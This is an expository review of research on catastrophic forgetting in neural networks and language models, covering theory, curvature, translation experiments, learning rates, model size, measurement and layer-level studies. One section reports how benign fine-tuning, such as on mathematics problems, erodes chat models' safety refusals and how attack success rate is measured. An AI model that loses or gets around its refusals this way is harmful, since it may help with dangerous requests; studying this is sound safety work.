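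Lee and colleagues derived equations for a student network's error over time as it learned from one teacher network and then another, and the equations closely matched simulations. Forgetting was worst when the teachers overlapped to an intermediate degree. When the teachers were identical, the error on the first task rose quickly after the switch and then settled at a low level. When they were unrelated, the error stayed flat for a while before rising somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggested that a student can devote separate hidden units to unrelated teachers but has trouble separating teachers that partly agree.

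In this model, the similarity between the teachers also affected how well the student learned the second task. Students with similar teachers improved faster at first but then got stuck, while students with nearly unrelated teachers went on to learn the second task well.

Lee and colleagues then separated two kinds of similarity between tasks: similarity in the features they use and similarity in the final step, called the readout. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles requires different features but can share a readout. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds of similarity were about equal. This part of the work relies on simulations of very wide networks, because the equations for them were too hard to analyse.

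The assumptions are far from language model fine-tuning. Inputs are random numbers. Every training step uses a fresh example, which rules out overfitting. Each task has its own output weights, whereas most language models use one output layer for all tasks.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that intermediate task similarity doesn't always cause the most forgetting, even in linear regression. They created the second task by randomly rotating the first task's inputs in a fraction α of the dimensions, so a larger α makes the tasks less similar. When the model has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, the worst-case forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which peaks at α = 0.5. When the model has only just enough weights, the worst-case forgetting is 2α, which is highest for the least similar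 tasks.

A complete rotation does little harm in a space with thousands of dimensions because two random directions there are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. In two dimensions, random directions are often at intermediate angles, which Evron and colleagues found to be the most damaging.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked this on small neural networks that learned to read handwritten digits, first from normal 28-by-28-pixel images and then from images with the pixels in a central square scrambled. With 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 units, the peak was less pronounced, and scrambling the whole image was about as bad as scrambling part of it. This fits the theory, though they acknowledge that scrambled-pixel tasks may be easier than real ones and that their measure of spare capacity differs from a deep network's width.

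*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) gives a theory of forgetting in networks that are both deep and very wide. When all tasks share one output layer, two measures of task similarity predict a wide range of forgetting behaviour. One compares the tasks' relevant features, and the other compares the rules that connect those features to the answers. When each task has its own output layer, performance changes abruptly as the tasks become less similar.

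These theories are hard to apply to French and Uzbek. Each defines similarity through angles between inputs or overlaps between teachers, which nobody can determine by looking at two collections of sentences. A label such as "related languages" therefore doesn't predict how much French a network will lose.

### Bounds that do not need a linear model

Two analyses from October 2026 drop the linear model, but they give only upper bounds on forgetting, which can be far above the actual amount. Loose bounds can mislead. Evron and colleagues had already traced an earlier analysis's conclusion that similar tasks are the riskiest to a loose upper bound.

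Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, studied training that passes over each task's data once. They assumed a convex loss, which has no separate valleys. Their bounds on forgetting never decrease as the distance between the best weights for two tasks grows, and they acknowledge that this misses the effect of intermediate similarity between tasks.

Cao and colleagues measured forgetting by how far the weights move from the old task's best values, which only roughly tracks the loss. In the two-weight example, the harmless move to (2.5, −0.5) counts as worse than the harmful move to (3, 1) because it is slightly longer. Their theorem doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses aren't convex, but experiments showed the same broad trends in small neural networks.

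Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, assumed neither convexity nor a particular architecture for their bound on the loss over the old training data. They followed the parameters step by step. One child step with learning rate η changes the parent loss by roughly

−η · (parent gradient · child gradient)

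A child step lowers the parent loss if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and raises it if they point in opposing directions. At the start of the two-weight example, the parent gradient is zero, so the first tiny step barely changes the parent loss. Halfway through, at (2, 1), the parent gradient is (1, 1) and the child gradient is (−1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so the parent loss is rising.

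Zheng and colleagues summed these products over all of training. Their bound on forgetting on the old training data is minus this sum, plus a term that depends on the squares of the learning rates. This term grows with the number of steps if the learning rate is constant, and stays limited if the rate shrinks during each task. The bound for new examples of the old task has two more terms, which account for the gap between training data and new data.

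The bound assumes a fixed limit on how steep and how curved the loss can be anywhere. Even the squared error in the two-weight example breaks the first assumption, because it gets steeper without limit as the weights move away from a solution. The sum of the products is also unknown before training, so the bound is more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting it.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a more practical bound for a single step. The forgetting is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch of child examples. Steps on high-loss examples can therefore cause the most forgetting, which is a reason to make those steps smaller. The proof assumes that the inputs and parameters are bounded and that the activation functions are smooth, which excludes standard rectified linear units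 because they have a sharp corner.

### Why child updates find the sensitive directions

The formula alone does not explain why forgetting is severe. A large network has millions of directions to move in, and its parent loss is sharply curved in very few of them. If child updates pointed in random directions, they would mostly avoid the sharply curved ones, and forgetting would be mild. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues similarly guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small updates on old tasks would mostly cancel out. Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the child's move as random relative to the parent's curved directions when they discussed how tight their upper bound on forgetting was.

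Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that training on a new task moves a network's parameters disproportionately in the directions where the old task's loss curves most sharply. They trained several kinds of image network on one task and then on another. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the new update lay along the 0.06% most sharply curved directions of the old loss, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The pattern persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the data can't fully explain it.

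Peng and colleagues attribute forgetting to the weights left by parent training. In a middle layer of a network, the gradient on a child example depends on the signal that arrives through the earlier layers and the error that comes back through the later ones. After parent training, those other layers pass on a few kinds of signal strongly and nearly block the rest. The parent loss is sensitive to the same few signals because the parent's outputs are computed through the same layers. The child gradient therefore lies in the same small part of the parameter space as the directions to which the parent loss is sensitive.

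A single-layer network has no other layers to filter the signal, so this effect is missing from the two-weight example and from Evron's theory. It appears in networks with two or more layers, and in the theorem it grows stronger with depth. The theorem covers only the first step of child training in networks of linear layers, with a penalty on large weights during parent training and child inputs that are random rotations of the parent's. Peng and colleagues leave its extension to nonlinear networks open.

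By contrast, the theory in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* predicts that depth reduces interference. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one is about the direction of the first update and the other is about the final outcome in very wide networks, where the distance the parameters move and the overall curvature also matter. Neither theory settles whether a deeper translation model would forget more.

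If curvature causes forgetting, flattening the parent loss should reduce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2020 with two scrambled-pixel digit tasks and training settings that favour flat solutions, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Forgetting was 19.4 on their scale when they used these settings for neither task, 12.5 for only the second, 4.8 for only the first, and 1.6 for both. Using the settings for the first task reduced forgetting more than using them for the second, as one would expect if the curvature of the parent loss controls forgetting.

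Watts and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in 2026. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters either normally or with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. They then fine-tuned the models on other data, including computer code. When 60-million-parameter models were compared at the same final loss on code, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the standard model and about 0.1 for the sharpness-aware one. The sharpness-aware models had lower curvature along the direction fine-tuning moved them.

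The second-order formula usually overestimated the observed forgetting. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, but less accurate at larger rates and for models pretrained on more text. For these models, it gives a rough upper limit on forgetting but can't replace measuring the parent loss.

The method partly carried over to a model with a billion parameters. Flattening the model late in pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems and by 35% after instruction training, but didn't help when the new data was music. Watts and colleagues do not yet know which properties of the child data determine whether a flatter parent model forgets less.

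## Measurements of the old skill while the new one is trained

Experimenters track forgetting by pausing child training at regular intervals and scoring the network on both tasks. The curve for the child task usually rises, and the curve for the parent task usually falls.

The performance curves for the parent and child tasks are hard to interpret separately. A network has usually forgotten nothing if it has learned nothing about the child task, so a method that appears to prevent forgetting may only have slowed down training. Careful experiments therefore compare networks that have reached the same level on the child task, even if one needed many more steps to get there.

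### A Czech parent retrained on Gujarati

Kocmi (2019), in *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, plotted transformer networks' scores on an old language pair while they trained on a new one. The parent models translated between Czech and English, and each scored above 20 BLEU after two million training steps. Kocmi then trained them on about 200,000 Gujarati-English sentence pairs and kept testing them on Czech.

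How quickly the network forgot Czech depended on whether the source or target language changed. When a network that translated English into Czech learned to translate English into Gujarati, its Czech score collapsed almost at once. The score fell slowly when a network that translated Czech into English learned to translate Gujarati into English, and it was still about 15 BLEU after child training.

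Part of the reason is that the English input didn't specify which language the first network should produce. During child training every English sentence came with a Gujarati translation, so the network learned to translate English into Gujarati. A Gujarati translation shares almost no words with a Czech reference, so its BLEU score is close to zero. Under the linear theory, this conflict between output languages is hopeless. The second network had no such conflict, because Czech and Gujarati sentences look nothing alike and English was the right output for both.

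Kocmi instead proposed that forgetting happens mostly in the decoder. The second network could already produce English, so it made smaller errors, and the gradients may have shrunk further on their way back to the encoder. The encoder would then have changed little and kept much of what it had learned about Czech. Kocmi did not measure the gradients, and the missing language label could by itself explain the first network's collapse. As future work, Kocmi suggested tagging each source sentence with the desired output language, which would help separate the two explanations.

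### Czech words in Estonian output

In another experiment, Kocmi measured the speed of the change as a network that translated English into Czech learned to translate English into Estonian. Every 250 steps, a language identification program labelled each character of the output. After 3,000 steps, or 43 minutes of training, less than 1% of the output was Czech. Child models usually train for at least 50,000 steps, even with very little data, so the network almost stopped producing Czech in the first few percent of its training.

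Kocmi then tested whether the trained child model still produced Czech. The model translated 100,000 English sentences from the parent's training data, since these were the most likely to trigger Czech words. Kocmi looked for output words with letters that exist in Czech but not in Estonian, and discarded sentences whose English source already contained such letters. That left 645 words out of 1.4 million. The most common was "kámo" ("buddy"), which appeared 49 times. The search would have missed Czech words without these letters, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

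In Kocmi's view, forgetting helps the child model in this setting. Researchers in other fields had found that a parent model can harm its child by passing on unsuitable behavior, known as negative transfer, but a network that quickly forgets Czech can't insert Czech words into Estonian text. Kocmi warned that negative transfer might return if later training methods cause less forgetting.

This is plausible, but Kocmi did not compare the child with one that retained Czech, so the benefit is unconfirmed. Fast forgetting also doesn't remove every harmful influence of a parent. An English-Czech child trained on 40.1 million sentence pairs scored 22.99 when it started from an English-Slovak parent trained on only 4.3 million, and 23.48 when it started from random parameters.

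A network can also forget part of a skill while it continues to train on the same task. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* describes an English-Czech network that trained once on each of 48.6 million sentence pairs, ordered from longest to shortest. Early in training it could produce long sentences, but it lost this ability as the examples became shorter. This is one reason translation software shuffles its training data by default.

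### Translation models that know many languages

Each of Kocmi's parent models was trained on one language pair. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) started with models already trained on many languages, fine-tuned them on a few language pairs, and tested them on pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning on 117,000 sentence pairs caused little forgetting in most models. Fine-tuning on 54 million caused much more, and models built only for translation fell to almost zero BLEU on some language pairs. The two datasets also differed in quality and in their languages, so Liu and Niehues repeated the experiment with samples from the larger one. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair, scores barely changed. With 120,000, the models began to forget, especially when translating into a language missing from the fine-tuning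 data. With 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe.

Liu and Niehues also tested whether forgetting depends on how a model is told which language to write. The translation-only models rely on a special marker for each language, while general chat models can follow a written instruction, such as one to translate into Indonesian. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the same chat model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, once with written instructions and once with markers. The fine-tuning data included languages related to Indonesian but not Indonesian itself. The BLEU score for translating English into Indonesian rose from 11.8 to 19.2 with instructions and to 14.0 with markers. Averaged over four source languages, however, the score for translating into Indonesian fell from 8.0 to 6.8 with instructions and to 5.2 with markers.

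This supports the idea that much of the collapse in Kocmi's first network came from uncertainty about the output language. Liu and Niehues describe a similar problem in models fine-tuned on German paired only with English. These models learn to output English for German input, and then translate German into Czech poorly, even though the fine-tuning data included both languages.

### The learning rate

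Two models can perform equally well on the child task and still differ greatly in how much they have forgotten. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters each on a collection of assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates. They compared the models at the same training loss and tested them on six general tasks. All the models lost some general ability, and those trained at higher learning rates lost more.

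Rofin and colleagues explain this by the effect of step length. In one of the models, doubling the length of a single step moved the internal representations about twice as far from the parent's but lowered the child loss by less than twice as much. A model that reaches a given loss in a few long steps has therefore drifted further from its parent than one that reaches it in many short steps.

A tiny learning rate isn't always the right choice for fine-tuning, because the model may never learn the child task properly. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* compares several approaches on a task with entirely new facts, made up of questions about 200 invented authors. It measures forgetting as the average change on four older tests of commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and instruction following.

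| Model | Learning rate | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Average change on old tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 |
| | Standard | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| | Small | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| | Adapted to the loss | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 52.8 | 0 |
| | Standard | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| | Small | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| | Adapted to the loss | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The adaptive schedule applies the single-step bound from the previous section. It divides a base learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss and caps the result at a fixed maximum. The model trains at half the base rate when this loss is 4 and at the full base rate when it is 1. Steps are therefore shortest at the start, when the child examples are least familiar.

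The two parent models lost most on different skills, which the average in the last column doesn't show. With the standard learning rate, Qwen lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and 9.4 on instruction following. Llama lost only 3.6 points on MMLU but 21.7 on instruction following. Both were trained on the same new data, so testing only one old skill would have misled readers about at least one of the models.

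Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that the weakness of a small learning rate is mostly that training takes longer. They pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns, but the number of steps needed was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. The models in the table with small learning rates may therefore have stopped training too early.

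### Longer pretraining and the limits of capacity

A language model that improves with more pretraining can still perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. The original model kept improving throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions began to get worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads). After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and 2% lower on a science exam than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

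Springer and colleagues then pretrained much smaller models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Longer pretraining therefore makes the parameters more sensitive to any change, so the child data can't be the whole cause. In the second-order formula, this greater sensitivity corresponds to a more sharply curved parent loss.

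One of the two main explanations for this sensitivity is that the parent model has run out of capacity. Earlier research estimated that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that nearly filled that capacity during pretraining can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of their 6-million-parameter model on Spanish. One had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. During fine-tuning, they penalized any change in the model's predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This is a modern form of pseudorehearsal, and it removes most of the forgetting that comes from overwriting old knowledge unnecessarily. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English, but the heavily trained one lost some English with every gain in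 Spanish.

Models can also forget when they have enough capacity for every task. Marek and colleagues also trained a model of 2 million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. Ordinary training wiped out its accuracy on the earlier tasks. When they mixed in examples that the model had generated itself, the same model kept all four skills. It therefore had enough capacity for all of them, just as McCloskey and Cohen's network had enough for both sets of sums.

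Rofin and colleagues favour the second explanation, which attributes forgetting to how pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, and the smaller steps let a model settle into regions where the loss curves more sharply. For most models the rate falls gradually as the number of training tokens grows, so the two effects are hard to separate. The developers of SmolLM3-3B, however, kept the learning rate constant for much of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of this model, the drift in its internal representations stayed constant until the learning rate began to fall, and then both drift and forgetting rose sharply. If the number of tokens were the main cause, the rise would probably have been steadier.

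Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation. Pretraining loss often drops quickly when the learning rate falls, so a model might also be approaching its capacity limit at that point. One of Marek's experiments addresses this objection. They pretrained small models with different learning rates but stopped each at the same loss on English. The models pretrained with higher learning rates still forgot less when they learned Spanish. This is good evidence that the course of training itself affects forgetting, though only for models of 6 million parameters. Most of Marek's models had fewer than 50 million parameters, and their experiments estimated capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring stored information.

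Both explanations can be true. A small model with a great deal of pretraining may forget because it has little spare capacity, while a model with plenty may still forget because its parent loss is sharply curved or because fine-tuning took large steps.

### Model size

If capacity matters, larger models should forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models pretrained on more data did forget less. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) summarize a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues as finding the opposite, with the loss of knowledge and reasoning growing with model size. But *RL's Razor* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that forgetting shrinks as models grow.

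Newer measurements are mixed on whether larger models forget less. Liu and Niehues found much less forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter translation model than in a half-billion-parameter model from the same family. Harmon and colleagues compared almost thirty pairs of models before and after further training, and found that larger models forgot slightly less after instruction training or specialization in code or mathematics. There was no clear relationship between size and forgetting when instruction-trained models underwent large amounts of extra reasoning training.

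By contrast, *RL's Razor* reports no benefit from size in Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but they lost as much of their old skill as the smaller ones for the same gain on the new task. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports no consistent effect of size across seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of general, legal and medical data.

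These results may be compatible if size matters mainly when a model is small for the amount of data it has learned. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for a model with one billion parameters, but only about 430 for one with seven billion. Consistent with this, Springer and colleagues saw no decline in the larger OLMo model at 3 trillion tokens. The models in *RL's Razor* and *CapTrack* all have more than three billion parameters, so capacity may matter less for them. But the studies also differ in their tasks, training methods and measures of forgetting, so this explanation is only a guess.

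### Losses that an average hides

Harmon and colleagues argue that a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of forgetting because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but ten answers that were right are now wrong and ten that were wrong are now right. Its backward transfer is zero, even though it has forgotten ten answers.

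They therefore count the two kinds of change separately. Lucky guesses complicate this, because a model that guessed correctly the first time may guess wrongly the second time without having forgotten anything. They estimate the share of questions that switch from right to wrong by luck as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) · (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of answer options. With four options, the example gives 0.2 / 3 · 0.2, or about 1.3%. Subtracting this from the observed 10% leaves about 8.7% as real forgetting. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer chooses evenly among the options, which real models often don't.

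Using this measure, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in most widely used training pipelines, less than the older literature suggests. The largest losses were often on questions about culture and general knowledge. An overall average would have hidden many of these losses, because scores in mathematics and logic rose after reasoning training.

Thede and colleagues found that a model can lose a skill while its headline scores improve. They tested each model on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, style, instruction following and tool use. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its scores for factual knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

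Fine-tuning on example answers caused the largest losses. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, caused smaller losses and sometimes restored abilities that the earlier fine-tuning had damaged. This suggests that some of the losses were not permanent.

### Refusals in chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime, usually after the models have learned general language skills. A customer who then fine-tunes such a model on other data adds another training phase. Refusing is now part of the old skill, and the customer's data seldom contains examples of it.

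*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the usual measurement. The experimenter sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a second language model judges whether each answer is unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = unsafe answers / harmful requests

The rate of unsafe answers is close to zero for a well-trained chat model. If the model gives unsafe answers to 24 of 300 requests after fine-tuning, the rate is 8%. A higher rate is worse, unlike a higher BLEU score or accuracy.

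Harmful training data would obviously weaken refusals, so experiments with harmless data that contains no refusals are more informative. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that such data can also weaken a model's safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened both models' safety, though less than training on harmful data did. The experiment used low-rank adapters, which add a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model, so freezing the original parameters did not protect the refusals.

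The loss of refusals looks more like the damage to general abilities in the other language model experiments, where the child data contained no examples that would have preserved the old skill. Mathematics problems don't contradict refusals the way Gujarati translations contradicted Czech ones in Kocmi's experiment. The loss of refusals matters more than the damage to general abilities, however, because a customer who checks only whether the model has improved at mathematics won't notice it.

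### Why the score fell

A falling parent score doesn't show why the network does worse on the parent test. Kocmi's first network would have scored almost zero on Czech whether child training had erased all its Czech or left it intact and merely switched the output to Gujarati. Kocmi's Estonian child model still occasionally produced the Czech word "kámo" after 75,000 steps, so at least a little Czech had survived in that case.

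Harmon and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which can count a question as forgotten when the model still knows the answer but no longer gives it in response to the usual prompt. For example, when they asked a model specialized for programming who the US president was, it might reply and then continue with computer code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. The scoring program had trouble finding the answer. Showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, and that improvement could not have come from new knowledge.

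It is also unclear why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several competing explanations. For example, safety training may affect little more than the first few words of an answer, or fine-tuning may push the parameters out of a region in which the model behaves safely. Either could raise the attack success rate. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals while the models could still detect harmful requests. The attack success rate alone could not have shown this, because a model that recognizes a dangerous request and answers it anyway gets the same score as one that no longer recognizes it.

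## Studies inside the network: where the change occurs and whether knowledge is erased

When a network's score on the parent task falls, researchers compare its layers with those of the parent network. They try to find out which layers' changes cause the loss, and whether the parent knowledge has been erased or just no longer reaches the output. Whether it has been erased matters for recovering the old skill, because a new prompt or a small correction may bring back hidden knowledge, but the model has to learn erased knowledge again.

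### Comparing layers before and after child training

One method is to feed the same inputs to the network before and after child training and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, scored the likeness of the two sets with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Let X hold one layer's activations before child training and Y its activations afterwards, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

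CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. For a layer with a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation. If the unit's activations on three images are 1, −1 and 0 before child training and 1, 0 and −1 after it, the score is 1² / (2 · 2) = 0.25.

CKA measures how much activations change, not whether the change causes forgetting. The score stays at 1 if every activation doubles or the whole pattern rotates, but the next layer's weights were fitted to the old values and may give wrong results for the new ones. A more direct test is to copy the parent's parameters back into some layers after child training and leave the other layers alone. If the parent score jumps, the changes in those layers contributed to the forgetting.

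Ramasesh and colleagues applied both methods to three kinds of image network. Each network learned to recognize five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then the other five. In all three, child training barely changed the layers near the input but greatly changed those near the output. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much more of the parent accuracy than resetting the same number of layers nearest the input. Rehearsal and elastic weight consolidation, which reduce forgetting, both worked by keeping the layers near the output closer to their parent state.

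They also rotated the child task's features until these were perpendicular to the parent's. The final layer's weights then changed considerably, but the parent predictions stayed the same. As in the two-weight example, the direction of the change matters more than its size.

Later studies of language models have located the damage elsewhere. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, compared the directions of weight updates from different stages of training and concluded that the layers nearest the input, including the input embeddings, mattered most. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, report that other studies have traced it to early attention layers or to the feed-forward blocks that follow attention. They attribute the disagreement to measures such as how far the weights moved, which show correlation but not cause.

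Han and colleagues instead froze one group of parameters at a time at its parent values while training the rest on Korean text. In five models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the part of the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. That part belongs mostly to word pieces that are rare in the new text. When the child data were English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, the feed-forward blocks accounted for more of the forgetting than the output embeddings did.

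Where forgetting occurs therefore seems to depend on the pair of tasks and on how the network is set up. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each group of classes had its own output layer, and child training did not change the old one. Forgetting could arise only in the shared layers, so the experiment could not have detected the output-layer damage that Han and colleagues found.

### Damage to individual attention heads

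Each attention layer in a transformer has several attention heads, and each head separately determines which earlier words to draw on. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used these heads to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

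They first looked for the model's circuit, the set of heads that carries out a task. They took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as which molecule they concerned, and replaced some heads' activations on the first question with those from the second. If the model then gave the answer to the second question, those heads carried the relevant information. They searched automatically for a small set of heads that had this effect, separately in the parent model and in each trained model.

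| Model | Heads in the circuit | Parent's circuit heads kept | Expected if heads were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 297 | 100% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column is based on the model's total of about 576 heads. On average, 265 heads drawn at random would include 46% of any given set. The supervised model therefore kept only slightly more of the parent's circuit than chance would produce, and a circuit that includes half of all heads gives only a coarse picture of which heads matter. Interpreting the figures properly also requires knowing how closely two searches on the same unchanged model agree.

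In the training runs that reached high science scores, the supervised model kept 63.5% of the parent's circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept 69.8% and 72.5%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued reinforcement learning may restore parts of the circuit. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised model, even though its outputs had moved further from the parent's, so the change in outputs was a misleading measure of forgetting in this comparison.

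This is weaker evidence than a layer reset. The reinforcement learning run started from the supervised model, so the study compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The circuit came from chemistry questions, which are close to the child task, whereas the tests of old abilities covered common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one model. Head damage and skill loss occurred together, but restoring the heads and checking whether the skills return would better test whether the damage caused the loss.

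Reinforcement learning may also forget less because it makes fewer unnecessary changes. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that the resistance to forgetting did not depend mainly on written-out reasoning or on a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It points to the size of the updates. In the method it studied, the weight of each sampled answer in the update is

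(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn 1, every difference from the average is zero, so there is nothing to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning keeps adjusting the parameters even on a question the model already answers correctly in its own words.

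### Evidence that the knowledge survives

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on the hidden activations of a network whose own parameters stay fixed. If the probe can sort the old classes, the activations still contain information about them, whatever the network's output layer does. Ramasesh and colleagues trained linear probes on the old five-class task, where guessing gives 20%:

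| Accuracy on the old classes (%) | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before child training | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After child training | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Probe on the network after child training | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The probes recovered most of the lost performance. They took input from all of the network's main stages, and after child training they relied less on the final layers. Much of the surviving information was therefore in the earlier layers, which fits the finding that the later layers had changed most.

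Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, and deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a probe trained on its last hidden layer. In their image experiments, a small amount of rehearsal prevented deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. Networks pretrained on other images showed almost no deep forgetting.

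Language models allow another test, because changing the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. If a new prompt restores an ability without containing the answers, the ability must still have been in the parameters. Suhas Kotha and colleagues used this approach to study fine-tuned models in 2024. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Harmon and colleagues summarize the explanation Kotha's group gives as a shift in which task the model infers from the prompt. A model must infer whether to answer a question, translate it or continue it, and fine-tuning on one task makes it more likely to infer that one. Kocmi's English-to-Czech network would be an extreme case of this shift if its Czech had survived the training on Gujarati.

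Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment that also rules out relearning as an explanation. They trained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it next on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, and later rose to about 20%. At various points they took a copy of the model, retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100% during the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end.

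One invented person's birthday cannot be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers, only restored its ability to respond to that kind of question. By this measure, child training had destroyed roughly 4% of the old knowledge, while the ordinary score suggested a loss of 80%.

### How old facts can disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues found a case in which recall of old facts partly recovered without retraining on them. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from a separate list of possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

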